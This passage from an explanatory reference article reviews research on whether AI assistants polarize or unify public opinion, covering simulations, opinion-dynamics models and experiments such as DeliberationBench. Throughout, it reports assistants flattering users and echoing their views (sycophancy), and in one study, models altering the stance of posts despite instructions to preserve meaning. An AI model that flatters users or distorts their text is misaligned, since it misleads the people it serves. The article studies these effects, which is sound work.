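3. He used data from the polling company YouGov on which assistants each party's supporters prefer, and assigned the simulated users to assistants accordingly.
4. Each assistant discussed each topic with simulated users several times.
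5. He estimated the user's view after the conversation as an average, with a weight of 80% on the user's initial position and 20% on the assistant's response.

beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* quotes the results. Grok steered conversations toward the center-right. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them toward the center-left, all by similar amounts. For most people Grok was a push to the right and the others a slight push to the left, but each of them pulled its own side's hardliners inward. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held after he accounted for sycophancy and for differences in who uses which product. Even when the assistants knew a user's leanings, they directed hardliners on both flanks away from extreme beliefs on average.

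The last step determines much of this in advance. Suppose Ruth is at 8 out of 10 on the assisted-dying law, Daniel is at 2, and the same weights apply to both.

| Assistant's answers | Ruth afterwards | Daniel afterwards | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 to both | 7.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 to both | 8.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 7 to Ruth, 4 to Daniel | 7.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
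| 8 to Ruth, 2 to Daniel | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 to Ruth, 0 to Daniel | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Averaging anyone's position with a less extreme one gives a less extreme result, whether the less extreme position has a weight of 2% or 20%. Under this formula, the new distance between two people is 80% of the old distance plus 20% of the distance between the answers they got, so they come together whenever the answers are closer to each other than the people are. The answers don't have to be moderate. An assistant that gave everybody the most extreme answer on the scale would bring Ruth and Daniel together as much as one that gave everybody a moderate answer, but it would move both of them toward the extreme.

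The analysis is therefore a useful test of what assistants say. The formula allowed for assistants that mirror or amplify each user's view, as in the last two rows of the table, but according to Burn-Murdoch the assistants tested didn't do so on average, even when they had information about the user's politics. This counts against the step in the opposing argument where assistants agree with users on both sides. The analysis can't show how people respond, because the response is built into the formula. A real Daniel might ignore the answer, or decide that the assistant is biased and harden his view. If Ruth moves a fifth of the way toward an answer of 6, and Daniel moves a tenth of his own distance from 6 in the other direction, they end up at 7.6 and 1.6, exactly as far apart as they began. Only experiments that measure real people's views before and after talking to an assistant, such as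 DeliberationBench, can settle this.

UnHerd objects to Burn-Murdoch's figure of a universal 20% shift toward whatever a model favors. Burn-Murdoch justified the figure with a study in *Science* of how well language models persuade people. According to UnHerd, the study doesn't support that figure, because it compared persuasion strategies using models that were instructed to persuade. The objection seems fair, though it concerns only the size of the shift, not its direction. People who ask an ordinary question probably move less than people a model is trying to persuade, so the true effect is probably smaller.

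UnHerd also argues that simulated users are an unproven stand-in for people, since nobody knows whether a language model that changes its answer has changed its belief, and models tend to be agreeable. By the magazine's own description, though, the calculation uses only the simulated user's initial opinion and the assistant's response, so the result doesn't depend on whether a simulated user can change its mind. The more serious problem is that simulated users may not talk like real people. A real Daniel might mention his church but not his party, argue for twenty minutes, or ask the question in a way that assumes the answer. If real people invite agreement more often than a model playing a persona does, assistants will mirror them more than they mirrored the simulated users.

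UnHerd also says the column completely ignored sycophancy. That conflicts with a passage beSpacific quotes, in which Burn-Murdoch says he accounted for it, though he may not have done so adequately.

His results also contain a hint of division that the headline leaves out. If Grok pushes most people right and the other assistants push most people left, some people must hold views between the two centers. Suppose two of them are both at 5 on the assisted-dying law, and one uses an assistant whose default is 4 while the other uses one whose default is 6. By the same formula, they finish at 4.8 and 5.2. Hardliners would move closer together, but people in the middle who had agreed would move slightly apart.

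### Alike in wording, in argument and in belief

Some people who accept that assistants pull everyone toward one center fear that this will destroy the variety a public needs. Whether uniformity would do more harm than division is a separate question. They may be worried about convergence in wording, arguments or beliefs, and any of these can change without the others.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users that have many good answers. They found that a single model tends to repeat itself and that models from different companies produce strikingly similar replies. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most replies described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. This is strong evidence that switching to a rival product won't necessarily get you a different idea. The study compared models'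 wording and ideas but didn't measure their effect on readers, so it can't show that anyone's thinking became more alike.

People then share some of this text as their own. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that essays people wrote with heavy help from a language model more often stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. The writer may still hold a firm view and have just accepted a draft that doesn't express it. But readers see only the essay, so the public will look more undecided to them than it is.

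The Oxford researchers who tested Grok also asked models from several providers to turn people's texts on disputed topics into better social media posts. The models changed the direction of the posts even when instructed to preserve the meaning, and they tended to change it the same way. They shifted posts toward support for gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. This mix doesn't match any party's program, and secular liberals and religious conservatives would each disagree with some of it. The models changed arguments and positions as well as wording. The researchers suggest that such small changes could add up across a network and move public opinion, but they base this on a simulation using network data from X and Facebook. Like the *Financial Times* analysis, the simulation assumes a rule for how readers respond.

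*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two experiments in which people used simulated social media sites, some with AI summaries of the discussion. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments but reduced their participation in the threads. The comments also became closer in meaning to the summaries. So someone who reads a summary before joining in tends to argue on its terms, even if she disagrees with it. This is convergence in how people argue. Two opponents who reply to the same four points are no closer to agreeing, but a fifth point that the summary left out may never come up.

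In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about disputed public questions, some of them with an autocomplete tool that kept suggesting text in favor of one side. The attitudes of people who had the tool moved toward that side. Most of them didn't notice the slant, and warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. Similar suggestions shown as plain text had less influence, so writing with the tool seems to have an effect beyond that of reading its arguments, perhaps because people come to believe what they have just seen themselves write. The study shows that a writing tool can change what people believe as well as what they write. But the researchers slanted the tool deliberately, and an ordinary writing assistant with a slight slant would presumably have less effect.

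### An assistant with a moral code

A default could also shape a more general belief about how to decide what is right. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Neither version discussed politics with the participants.

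In the first experiment 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later each of them went through the same dilemmas again with one of the two assistants, discussing each one before giving a verdict, and two weeks after that they judged them a third time alone. All the dilemmas involve a harmful act. In ten of them the act brings about a greater good, so the two moral views conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, and both views reject it. Comparing the two sets lets researchers separate a person's concern for results from her aversion to doing harm. Write Rᵢ for the share of harmful acts she rejects when the views conflict, and R꜀ for the share she rejects when they agree. The usual method, called process dissociation, then calculates two scores:

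U = R꜀ − Rᵢ

D = Rᵢ ÷ (1 − U)

U is the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. If Ruth rejects nine of the ten acts that do no good on balance but only four of the ten that do, her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and her D is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. She cares about results, and where results don't decide the matter for her, she is strongly averse to doing harm. Someone who always went by results would have a U of 1, and calculating D would then mean dividing by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to drop five participants across their two experiments.

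People moved toward the ethic of the assistant they had talked to. Right after the conversations, the group with the rule-based assistant was 0.90 standard deviations more deontological than the other group, and the group with the outcome-based assistant was 0.98 standard deviations more utilitarian. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by about 40% and the second by about a quarter, a considerable decline that Lyu and colleagues describe as only slight decay. The remaining differences were still large for an experiment of this kind.

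Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and discussed all of them with the assistant in between. The lasting effect may therefore partly reflect that some participants remembered their verdicts on those cases, without having changed how they think about new ones. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have been a better check.

The second experiment partly answers the objection, because it tested views on topics the assistants hadn't discussed. Its 274 American participants included a control group that judged the dilemmas without any assistant. Afterwards everyone rated 11 proposed new policies, including legal euthanasia and physician-assisted dying. The rule-based assistant again made people more deontological than the control group, by 0.77 standard deviations, and this shift was linked to lower support for the new policies.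 For assisted dying, the estimated effect through this shift was a drop of 0.22 points in agreement and 0.24 in intention to vote for the law, though the margin of error reached almost to zero. The outcome-based assistant made people more utilitarian, by 0.67 standard deviations, but this had no detectable effect on their support for any of the policies. This may be because people who want the best results can still disagree about what a law's results would be.

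The policies that lost support were a mix of left and right, including abortion rights and gun restrictions but also compulsory military service and harsh interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues argue that this happened because people who worry more about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. So if a popular assistant habitually argued from rules, it might draw users toward existing law on many issues. That center would vary by country, since assisted dying, for example, is legal in the Netherlands but forbidden in some other countries. Every policy in the experiment was new, so the experiment didn't test whether the same people would also resist repealing a law.

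These assistants had a built-in moral code and argued for it through 20 dilemmas in a row, far more moral instruction than a person gets by asking for advice about a quarrel. The tests also compare only group averages, so they don't show whether the members of either group became more alike.

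## The case that both effects act at once, with a model of their balance

An assistant can flatter users and still pull them toward its default. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, language models rated the ordinary chatbot's replies. By those ratings, the chatbot was more likely to agree with participants than to disagree in all 30 tasks, and it tended to flatter them more than criticize them. Yet the same conversations drew people's choices closer together. The amount of flattery in a reply therefore doesn't determine whether it divides people or draws them together, and assistants may be doing both at once.

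### Different things and different people

Both effects could coexist if each acted on a different part of the answer. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled ratings makes opinions more uniform, while unlimited personalization risks filter bubbles, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which assistants would adapt their style, tone and level of detail to each user, apply extra safeguards to questions about values, and keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. Ruth might get a short, warm answer and Daniel a long, formal one, but both would read the same findings on whether frail patients feel pressured.

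That boundary is hard to maintain because Gârbacea counts emphasis among the things companies may safely personalize, and emphasis can determine which true findings a user notices. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, selectively presented facts were enough to mislead a careful reasoner. Gârbacea also wants personalized assistants to show users a range of viewpoints, which would limit the problem if companies did it.

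The effects could also act on different people. An essay in the magazine Nautilus describes how a chatbot could lead millions of users with similar personalities and chat histories to one conclusion, "like marbles all rolling downhill into a basin", while each of them takes it for a personal discovery. If every type of user were led to the same conclusion, the whole public would converge. If each type were led to a different one, people would become more like others of their type, and the types might stay as far apart as before or move further apart. The essay describes what could happen in principle and doesn't estimate how many different conclusions users would reach.

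### Why both effects might stay small

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect little of either effect. In their preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, they argue that fears about AI's influence on political information and persuasion are probably exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce at scale. AI would mostly reinforce existing habits, with people who follow politics asking assistants about it and others asking about things like recipes.

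They do expect larger effects in two areas. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to monitor people and produce content, and governments that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into it, which could move the default for a whole country at once.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion. *Misinformation reloaded?*, an earlier commentary, called fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown". Much of that debate concerned people who set out to mislead voters, and those people first have to get voters' attention. But an assistant already has the user's attention, because the user asked it a question.

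What people would have read otherwise also matters. In trials with 2,858 participants, talking to an AI model raised political knowledge as much as searching the internet did (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). Replacing a search engine with an assistant may therefore change what people know less than it seems to. The evidence on persuasion fits the small-effects view less well. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models persuade people better than standard campaign advertisements do. Such advertisements persuade fairly little, though, and the experiments in the next section address how far ordinary answers move people.

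### Older models of agreement and disagreement

DeGroot (1974) introduced a model of how people in a group influence one another's opinions. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbors', using fixed weights (Wolitzky, 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*). Suppose Ruth is at 8 out of 10 on the assisted-dying law and Daniel is at 2, and each gives 70% weight to their own view and 30% to the other's. After one round they are at 6.2 and 3.8, after two they are at about 5.5 and 4.5, and they eventually converge on 5.

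Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, note that disagreement often persists in social groups, and that researchers have tested few of the models against data. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed an explanation for this disagreement. In their model, whatever first gave people their opinions keeps influencing them in every round. If Ruth and Daniel each give 20% weight to their starting view in every round, and average as before with the other 80%, their opinions settle at about 5.9 and 4.1. DeGroot's consensus is the limiting case in which the weight on the starting view falls to zero.

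Friedkin and Johnsen concluded that one process of influence can produce either conformity or conflict, depending on the weights, and this also applies to assistants. Sociologists who studied conformity had been at odds for decades with those who studied conflict, but the two groups didn't need different theories of influence.

### A model of the balance

The following model applies this idea to an assistant. It is this reference's own illustration and has not been fitted to data.

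Put the public's starting average at zero, so that a view of +3 is three points more favorable to the law than average. A user holds the view b, and the assistant gives the answer a:

a = (1 − s)·m + s·g·b

Here m is the default and s is the weight the assistant puts on the user's view, from 0 to 1. The amplification g is 1 if the assistant gives the view back unchanged and more than 1 if it gives it back stronger. The user then moves a fraction w of the way toward the answer:

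new b = (1 − w)·b + w·a

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

new b = (1 − w + w·s·g)·b + w·(1 − s)·m

The last term is the same for every user, so it moves the whole public in one direction without changing the distances between people. Only the multiplier in front of b, 1 − w + w·s·g, changes those distances. Each conversation multiplies the spread by this amount, so the spread grows only if s·g is greater than 1.

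The table uses w = 0.2, the weight assumed in the *Financial Times* analysis. This is probably too high for ordinary questions. The public's average is 5 and the default is 6, so m is 1. Ruth starts at 8 and Daniel at 2.

| Assistant | s·g | Ruth and Daniel after one conversation | Spread after one, as a multiple of the original | Spread after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, g = 1 | 0.5 | 7.8 and 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
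| s = 0.5, g = 2 | 1.0 | 8.1 and 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s = 0.8, g = 1.5 | 1.2 | 8.2 and 1.9 | 1.04 | 1.48 |

If the assistant mirrors the user's view without amplifying it, g is 1 and s·g can't exceed 1, so mirroring slows convergence but doesn't reverse it. Even an assistant that gives 90% weight to the user's view would cut the spread of opinion by about 18% over ten conversations. An assistant can increase the spread only if it amplifies users' views, and it has to amplify them more if it gives them less weight.

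A reply can amplify a view without its wording showing it, though. Given what Rathje and colleagues found about one-sided facts, a reply that only tells Daniel he is right may still point him to a position beyond the one he stated, and its g would then be above 1.

In the third row, both effects act at once. The spread of opinion grows by 48%, and the public's average moves 48% of the way to the default.

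The growth in spread is also easily reversed in this model. When a user asks a question without revealing any view, s is 0 and the conversation multiplies the spread by 0.8. At the third row's rate of 1.04, it takes between five and six amplified conversations to offset one of these. Even a strongly amplifying assistant would therefore divide people only if they nearly always revealed their views.

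Users also differ in which assistant they get. Suppose the default sits exactly at the public's average, nine users in ten get the assistant in the first row, and one in ten gets the assistant in the third. After ten conversations, the spread of the whole public has fallen to 57% of its original value, so a survey would show convergence. But the users in the other tenth are almost 50% farther from the center than when they started, and they account for two-thirds of the remaining variance.

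### When people drift back to their original views

So far the users have had no lasting attachment to where they started. Following Friedkin and Johnsen, suppose that after each conversation people drift a fraction h of the way back to their original view, b₀:

new b = h·b₀ + (1 − h)·[(1 − w)·b + w·a]

With an assistant that mirrors but doesn't amplify, views settle where the new b equals the old one. Solving for b gives

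b = (h·b₀ + k·m) ÷ (h + k), where k = (1 − h)·w·(1 − s)

This is a weighted average of the original view and the default. With h = 0.05 and w = 0.2, the weight on the original view is 0.34 when s is 0.5 and 0.72 when s is 0.9. Ruth and Daniel settle at about 6.7 and 4.6 with the less mirroring assistant, and at about 7.4 and 3.1 with the more mirroring one. Mirroring now permanently reduces convergence as well as delaying it, but it still doesn't leave people further apart than they began. Attachment limits how far an amplifying assistant can drive people apart, but here too the final spread can exceed the original only if s·g exceeds 1.

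Attachment also matters a lot for the small-effects view. Suppose each answer moves people only a tenth as much, so that w is 0.02, and take the half-mirroring assistant from the first row of the table. Without attachment, 90% of the original spread remains after ten conversations, but only 37% after a hundred. A small w slows the effect, but the effect can still become large if people use the product for years. With attachment, at h = 0.05, the same users would keep 84% of their original spread no matter how many conversations they had.

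Fading is therefore as important to measure as the first shift. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the initial shift in opinion remained when Lin's team contacted participants again weeks after they had talked to a persuasive chatbot. This single follow-up is consistent with two very different long-term outcomes. If people drift two-thirds of the way back to their original view before every new conversation, h is about 0.67, and they would keep 95% of their original spread even with w at 0.2 and s at 0.5. But if the remaining third is permanent, the remaining shifts add up, and ten conversations would reduce the spread to about 71% of the original.

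### Two groups with two assistants

*Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) notes that disagreement can persist even in a network where all influence is positive, if some members respond to outside signals. Two assistants with different defaults would be such signals.

Suppose party A's supporters all use an assistant with the default m₁, and party B's all use one with the default m₂. With g = 1 and h = 0, each conversation moves each party's average a fraction w·(1 − s) of the way to its own default:

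new gap = [1 − w·(1 − s)]·gap + w·(1 − s)·(m₂ − m₁)

The gap between the parties tends to m₂ − m₁, the distance between the two defaults, whatever it was at the start.

The six users from the first section had party averages of 4 and 6 and an overall spread of 3.1. Suppose party A has a default of 3 and party B a default of 7, with w = 0.2 and s = 0.5. After ten conversations, the gap between the parties grows from 2 to 3.3, but the overall spread falls to 1.9 because the members of each party become much more alike. With one shared default, the gap would fall to 0.7.

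That example assumes perfect sorting, meaning that all of each party's supporters use their own side's assistant. If only 60% do and the other 40% use the rival assistant, the gap between the party averages tends toward 0.8. Keeping the original gap of 2 would require 75% to use their own side's assistant. The effect of rival defaults therefore depends heavily on how closely people's choice of product follows their politics, which a later section covers.

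In *Electronic Communities*, a 1997 working paper later published as *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (2005), Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson modeled whether the internet would integrate people or split them into special-interest groups. They assumed that each person can keep up only a limited number of contacts. Geography forces some variety on those contacts, since the baker lives near the butcher and the brewer. Once people can reach anyone, they choose their contacts according to their tastes.

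Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson give an example with twelve people and three types of knowledge. They measure the similarity between two people's knowledge from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for the same mix. Average similarity is 0.77 when people have local contacts of every type, but drops to 0.27 when they can reach everyone and choose only their own type. Even a mild preference for one's own type lowers it. In another example, where each person has two contacts, committing just one of them to the person's own type lowers average similarity from 0.69 to 0.44. A preference for variety raises similarity instead, so they don't claim that better connections must divide people.

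A mild preference is enough to separate people in their model, while users in the model of assistants still converge if the assistant mirrors them only mildly. Their web users have no common source, so each contact with someone similar replaces contact with someone different. An assistant's user gets some of the default in every answer unless s is 1. If rival products also have nearly the same default, people still move toward the same place whichever one they choose.

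### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people move toward an answer by the same fraction however far it is from their own view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes the Hegselmann-Krause model, in which people respond only to opinions close enough to their own. This could reverse one of the results above. Suppose Daniel, at 2, ignores any answer more than three points away. A default of 6 has no effect on him, but a half-mirroring assistant answers 4 and moves him to 2.4. Some sycophancy might then help an assistant bring people together, because its answers would be close enough to their views to influence them.

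People might also react against an answer and move away from it. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* reports that such "boomerang effects" sometimes appear between pairs of people, but that the literature doesn't show they matter in larger networks.

The users in the model never talk to each other. If Ruth and Daniel also argued over dinner, DeGroot's averaging would pull their opinions together, and that pull might outweigh a multiplier as small as 1.04. The model also keeps the default fixed, whereas a real default may shift with public opinion. Dehghani, a researcher quoted by USC Dornsife, describes a feedback loop in which text produced by assistants becomes part of shared knowledge and then helps train later models.

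Like any rating scale, the model leaves out how certain people are, their reasons and how they word their views. Its scale also has no endpoints, whereas on a real scale from 0 to 10, the spread of opinion must stop growing when people reach the ends.

Simulated users can't easily fill these gaps, because the equation that best describes their opinions depends on which language model simulates them. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) fitted classical equations to discussions among language-model agents. Friedkin and Johnsen's model best described agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but a model in which opinions move toward the ends of the scale best described those built on Claude Sonnet 5.

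### The quantities in dispute

In terms of the model, the four views disagree about the following quantities:

| Quantity | Assistants divide | Assistants draw together | Both at once | Both stay small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s·g, how strongly answers return the user's view | Above 1 | Well below 1 | Above 1 for some people or topics | Matters little |
| w, how far one answer moves a user | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Small |
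| h, how strongly people return to their original view | Weak | Weak | Varies | Strong compared with w·(1 − s) |
| Distance between rival defaults | Large, if users sort by politics | Small | Large enough to separate some groups | Matters little |
| Share of people who ask about politics | Large | Large | Varies by group | Small |

The last row can outweigh the others. If only one adult in ten asks an assistant about politics, and the default matches the public's average, ten conversations with the half-mirroring assistant would reduce the spread of opinion across the whole public by less than 5%. The effect on public life could be larger, since the people who ask may also be the ones who vote and argue most.

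Researchers can estimate s and g without human participants by having simulated users with different politics question the same product. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes such an audit of ChatGPT and Grok. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) calls it an open question how far current assistants already align with their users' opinions. Estimating w requires experiments on people, and estimating h requires experiments that test the same people several times.

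## What conversations with ordinary assistants do to people's views

Most of the experiments described so far used chatbots that researchers had told to agree with people, challenge them or argue for one side. To learn how an ordinary assistant affects people's views, researchers have to leave its usual behavior mostly unchanged and compare people who consult it with people who don't. Two large experiments from 2026 did this. In one, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. In the other, average opinions shifted, but people stayed about as far apart as before.

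### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick tasks that would favor a particular result. Some tasks, such as working out a tax bill, have a correct answer. Others depend on what a person wants or values, such as deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation.

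Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten tasks and began each by saying which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided straight away, while on others they first spent about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated products like ChatGPT, or with a version of it that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. An opening message, which participants could edit, told the chatbot which way they leaned.

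The standard chatbot mostly gave participants arguments for the side they leaned toward. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model check every conversation against a list of 201 considerations. Of those the standard chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

On tasks without a chat, the choices of people with opposite leanings averaged 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chat with the standard chatbot reduced that distance by about a fifth, to 0.81, and both sides moved by about the same amount. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, the distance was 1.00. If this chat had no effect, a difference from no chat at least this large would still turn up about a third of the time (p = 0.34).

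Extra sycophancy therefore canceled most of the convergence but didn't push people's views further apart. Few users are likely to encounter that much sycophancy by default. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and none took the user's side as often as the more sycophantic chatbot did.

A chatbot can mostly argue for someone's leaning and still move them away from it. Conlon and Schwardmann's main explanation is that people have often overlooked the reasons against their own leaning, so those reasons count for more when they hear them. One participant was leaning toward taking on more paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that this could raise earnings, but that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. The participant surely knew that more jobs meant more money, but may not have thought about the tedium.

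The accuracy results support this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the standard chatbot. The convergence also depended more on the share of supporting arguments than on how agreeable or flattering the chatbot was. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts move people more than validation does.

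Accuracy also helps to rule out the possibility that the chatbot only confused people and made their choices more random. Such randomness could look like convergence, because someone already near the end of a scale can only move inward, but it wouldn't make answers more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether convergence was stronger where choices lay near the ends of the scale, and found no such pattern once they left out the three tasks with only two options. Convergence was also no stronger on tasks where people took longer to decide, so extra thinking time probably doesn't explain it.

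The two-option tasks inflate the headline estimate of convergence, however. Someone who would already vote for a policy can change only by not voting for it. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead measured how certain people were about the better option, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. The smaller figure is probably safer to use.

They also compared this figure with forecasts from 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 85% correctly expected the standard chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming it was, 82% expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. Six expected both that the standard chatbot would bring people's views closer together and that sycophancy would work against this. Most of the researchers seem to have assumed that an assistant that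 flatters people must also polarize them.

People also became more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. The added certainty is reasonable where their answers also improved. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and apparently improved accuracy less. Measuring only the distance between choices would not have revealed this problem.

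### Sixty-five policy proposals

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared assistants with deliberative polls. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens, gives them balanced briefing materials, has them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then surveys them again. It is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issues properly.

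The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, climate policy, voting rules and how AI chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and gave each one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the model had its default behavior, except for an instruction not to reveal its name. The suggested opening message asked for a discussion partner to help the participant explore their own views, without saying what those views were.

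The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction.

The average shift on each proposal tended to match the shift in the earlier deliberative poll. Conversations about travel produced no such match, so the policy discussion seems to have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues also found no reliable differences between the six models' effects on people's views, even though participants rated some models quite differently. GPT-5, for example, scored lower than most for accuracy and enjoyment.

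This is some of the best evidence that competing assistants share a center. Grok users' views moved in much the same way as Claude users' views. The experiment measured this in real people, whereas the *Financial Times* analysis assumed how people would respond. Users also moved in roughly the same direction as other citizens do after informed discussion. That is reassuring, but a deliberative poll isn't a neutral standard, because experts and organizers choose the briefing material.

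But people's views didn't become more alike. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and by 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise from before to after the conversations was statistically clear, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so this is not strong evidence that the assistants divided people.

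The gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't narrow either. It had narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but after the conversations with assistants it was 0.03 points wider (p = 0.71). That estimate and its p-value imply a margin of error of roughly 0.16 points. The experiment can therefore rule out a narrowing as large as the one in the polls, but the assistants could still have narrowed or widened the gap by a tenth of a point. Hewitt and colleagues also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

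### A common shift without convergence

The previous section's model produces this pattern when an assistant amplifies users' views just enough to offset the pull of its default (s·g = 1). In that section's table, such an assistant moved Ruth from 8 to 8.1 and Daniel from 2 to 2.1, which raised their average but left the distance between them unchanged.

But the result doesn't prove that the assistants amplified anyone's views. Participants didn't have to state a view at the start, so strong amplification seems unlikely, at least early in the conversation. A simpler possibility is that a new argument for wind power moves a supporter and an opponent by about the same amount. In the model, people move toward a position, but real people may just add the argument to the reasons they already have.

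A third possibility is that views did converge somewhat, but differences between conversations hid it. Users steer their own conversations, so two people who start with the same view can end with different ones. Suppose views start with a standard deviation of 3, and each person moves one point up or down at random. The standard deviation rises to √(9 + 1), or about 3.16, although nothing has drawn anyone toward an extreme. If the assistant also pulls everyone 5% of the way toward a common answer, the standard deviation ends at about 3.02, close to where it started. A researcher who looked only at the overall spread would miss the pull.

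### Why one experiment found convergence and the other did not

The experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Hewitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people gave | Decisions on 30 tasks | Opinions on 65 policy proposals |
| Opening message | States the user's leaning | Doesn't state the user's view |
| Typical conversation | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Comparison | No chat | Views beforehand, and a chat about travel |
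| Measure | Gap between people with opposite leanings | Standard deviation, and gap between parties |
| Result | Gap fell by 0.22 standard deviations | Standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, party gap roughly unchanged |

The difference is more surprising given the opening messages. An assistant that knows which way someone leans has more opportunity to mirror them, yet views converged in the experiment where the assistant knew this from the start.

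Conlon and Schwardmann found that convergence was about as strong on moral and subjective tasks as on the others, so their results don't support the general idea that people are more willing to change a decision than an opinion. But none of their tasks, which included dividing $3 with a stranger, involved a question on which people identify with a side. They accept that sycophancy might do more harm on such questions, and note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on attitudes to four highly polarized issues. Political identity may well explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, although the explanation would then be what the questions were about, rather than whether they measured choices or attitudes.

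**New and settled questions.** Participants in the decision experiment had only just formed their leanings, while many people have held views on taxes for years. The chatbot proposals allow a rough test of whether new questions lead to convergence, since few people have long-standing opinions on whether a chatbot meant for amusement should be unpredictable and edgy. People moved further on these proposals than on the political ones, but spread rose rather than fell, and by almost the same amount as on the political ones. People seem to be easier to move on new questions, but they don't seem to move toward each other.

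Findings in other studies have also depended on the comparison group. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people feel more in the right than disapproval did. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

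It is less likely to explain the difference here, because neither skipping the chat nor talking about travel gives anyone new arguments on the question. But putting a view into words might change it even if nobody answers. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice experiment on attitudes to feminism with 616 participants, has a better comparison because people in its control group recorded their own views aloud without talking to an assistant.

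The practical effect of assistants depends on what people would have done without them. If Daniel would otherwise have thought about assisted dying alone, an assistant may leave him no further from Ruth. If he would otherwise have joined a careful discussion with people who disagree with him, the public loses the convergence that deliberative polls produce. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that assistants may have failed to match the polls because they are more sycophantic than human opponents, but they didn't test this. Ten minutes with an assistant is also much shorter than a deliberative poll.

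**The measure of polarization** explains more than one might expect. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of two groups. Random movements within a group mostly cancel out in its average, but they do affect a standard deviation. If equal numbers leaned each way, the formula from the first section implies that the fall in the gap between the averages, from 1.03 to 0.81, would reduce the overall standard deviation by only about 5%. If choices within each group also became about 7% more scattered, the overall standard deviation wouldn't fall at all.

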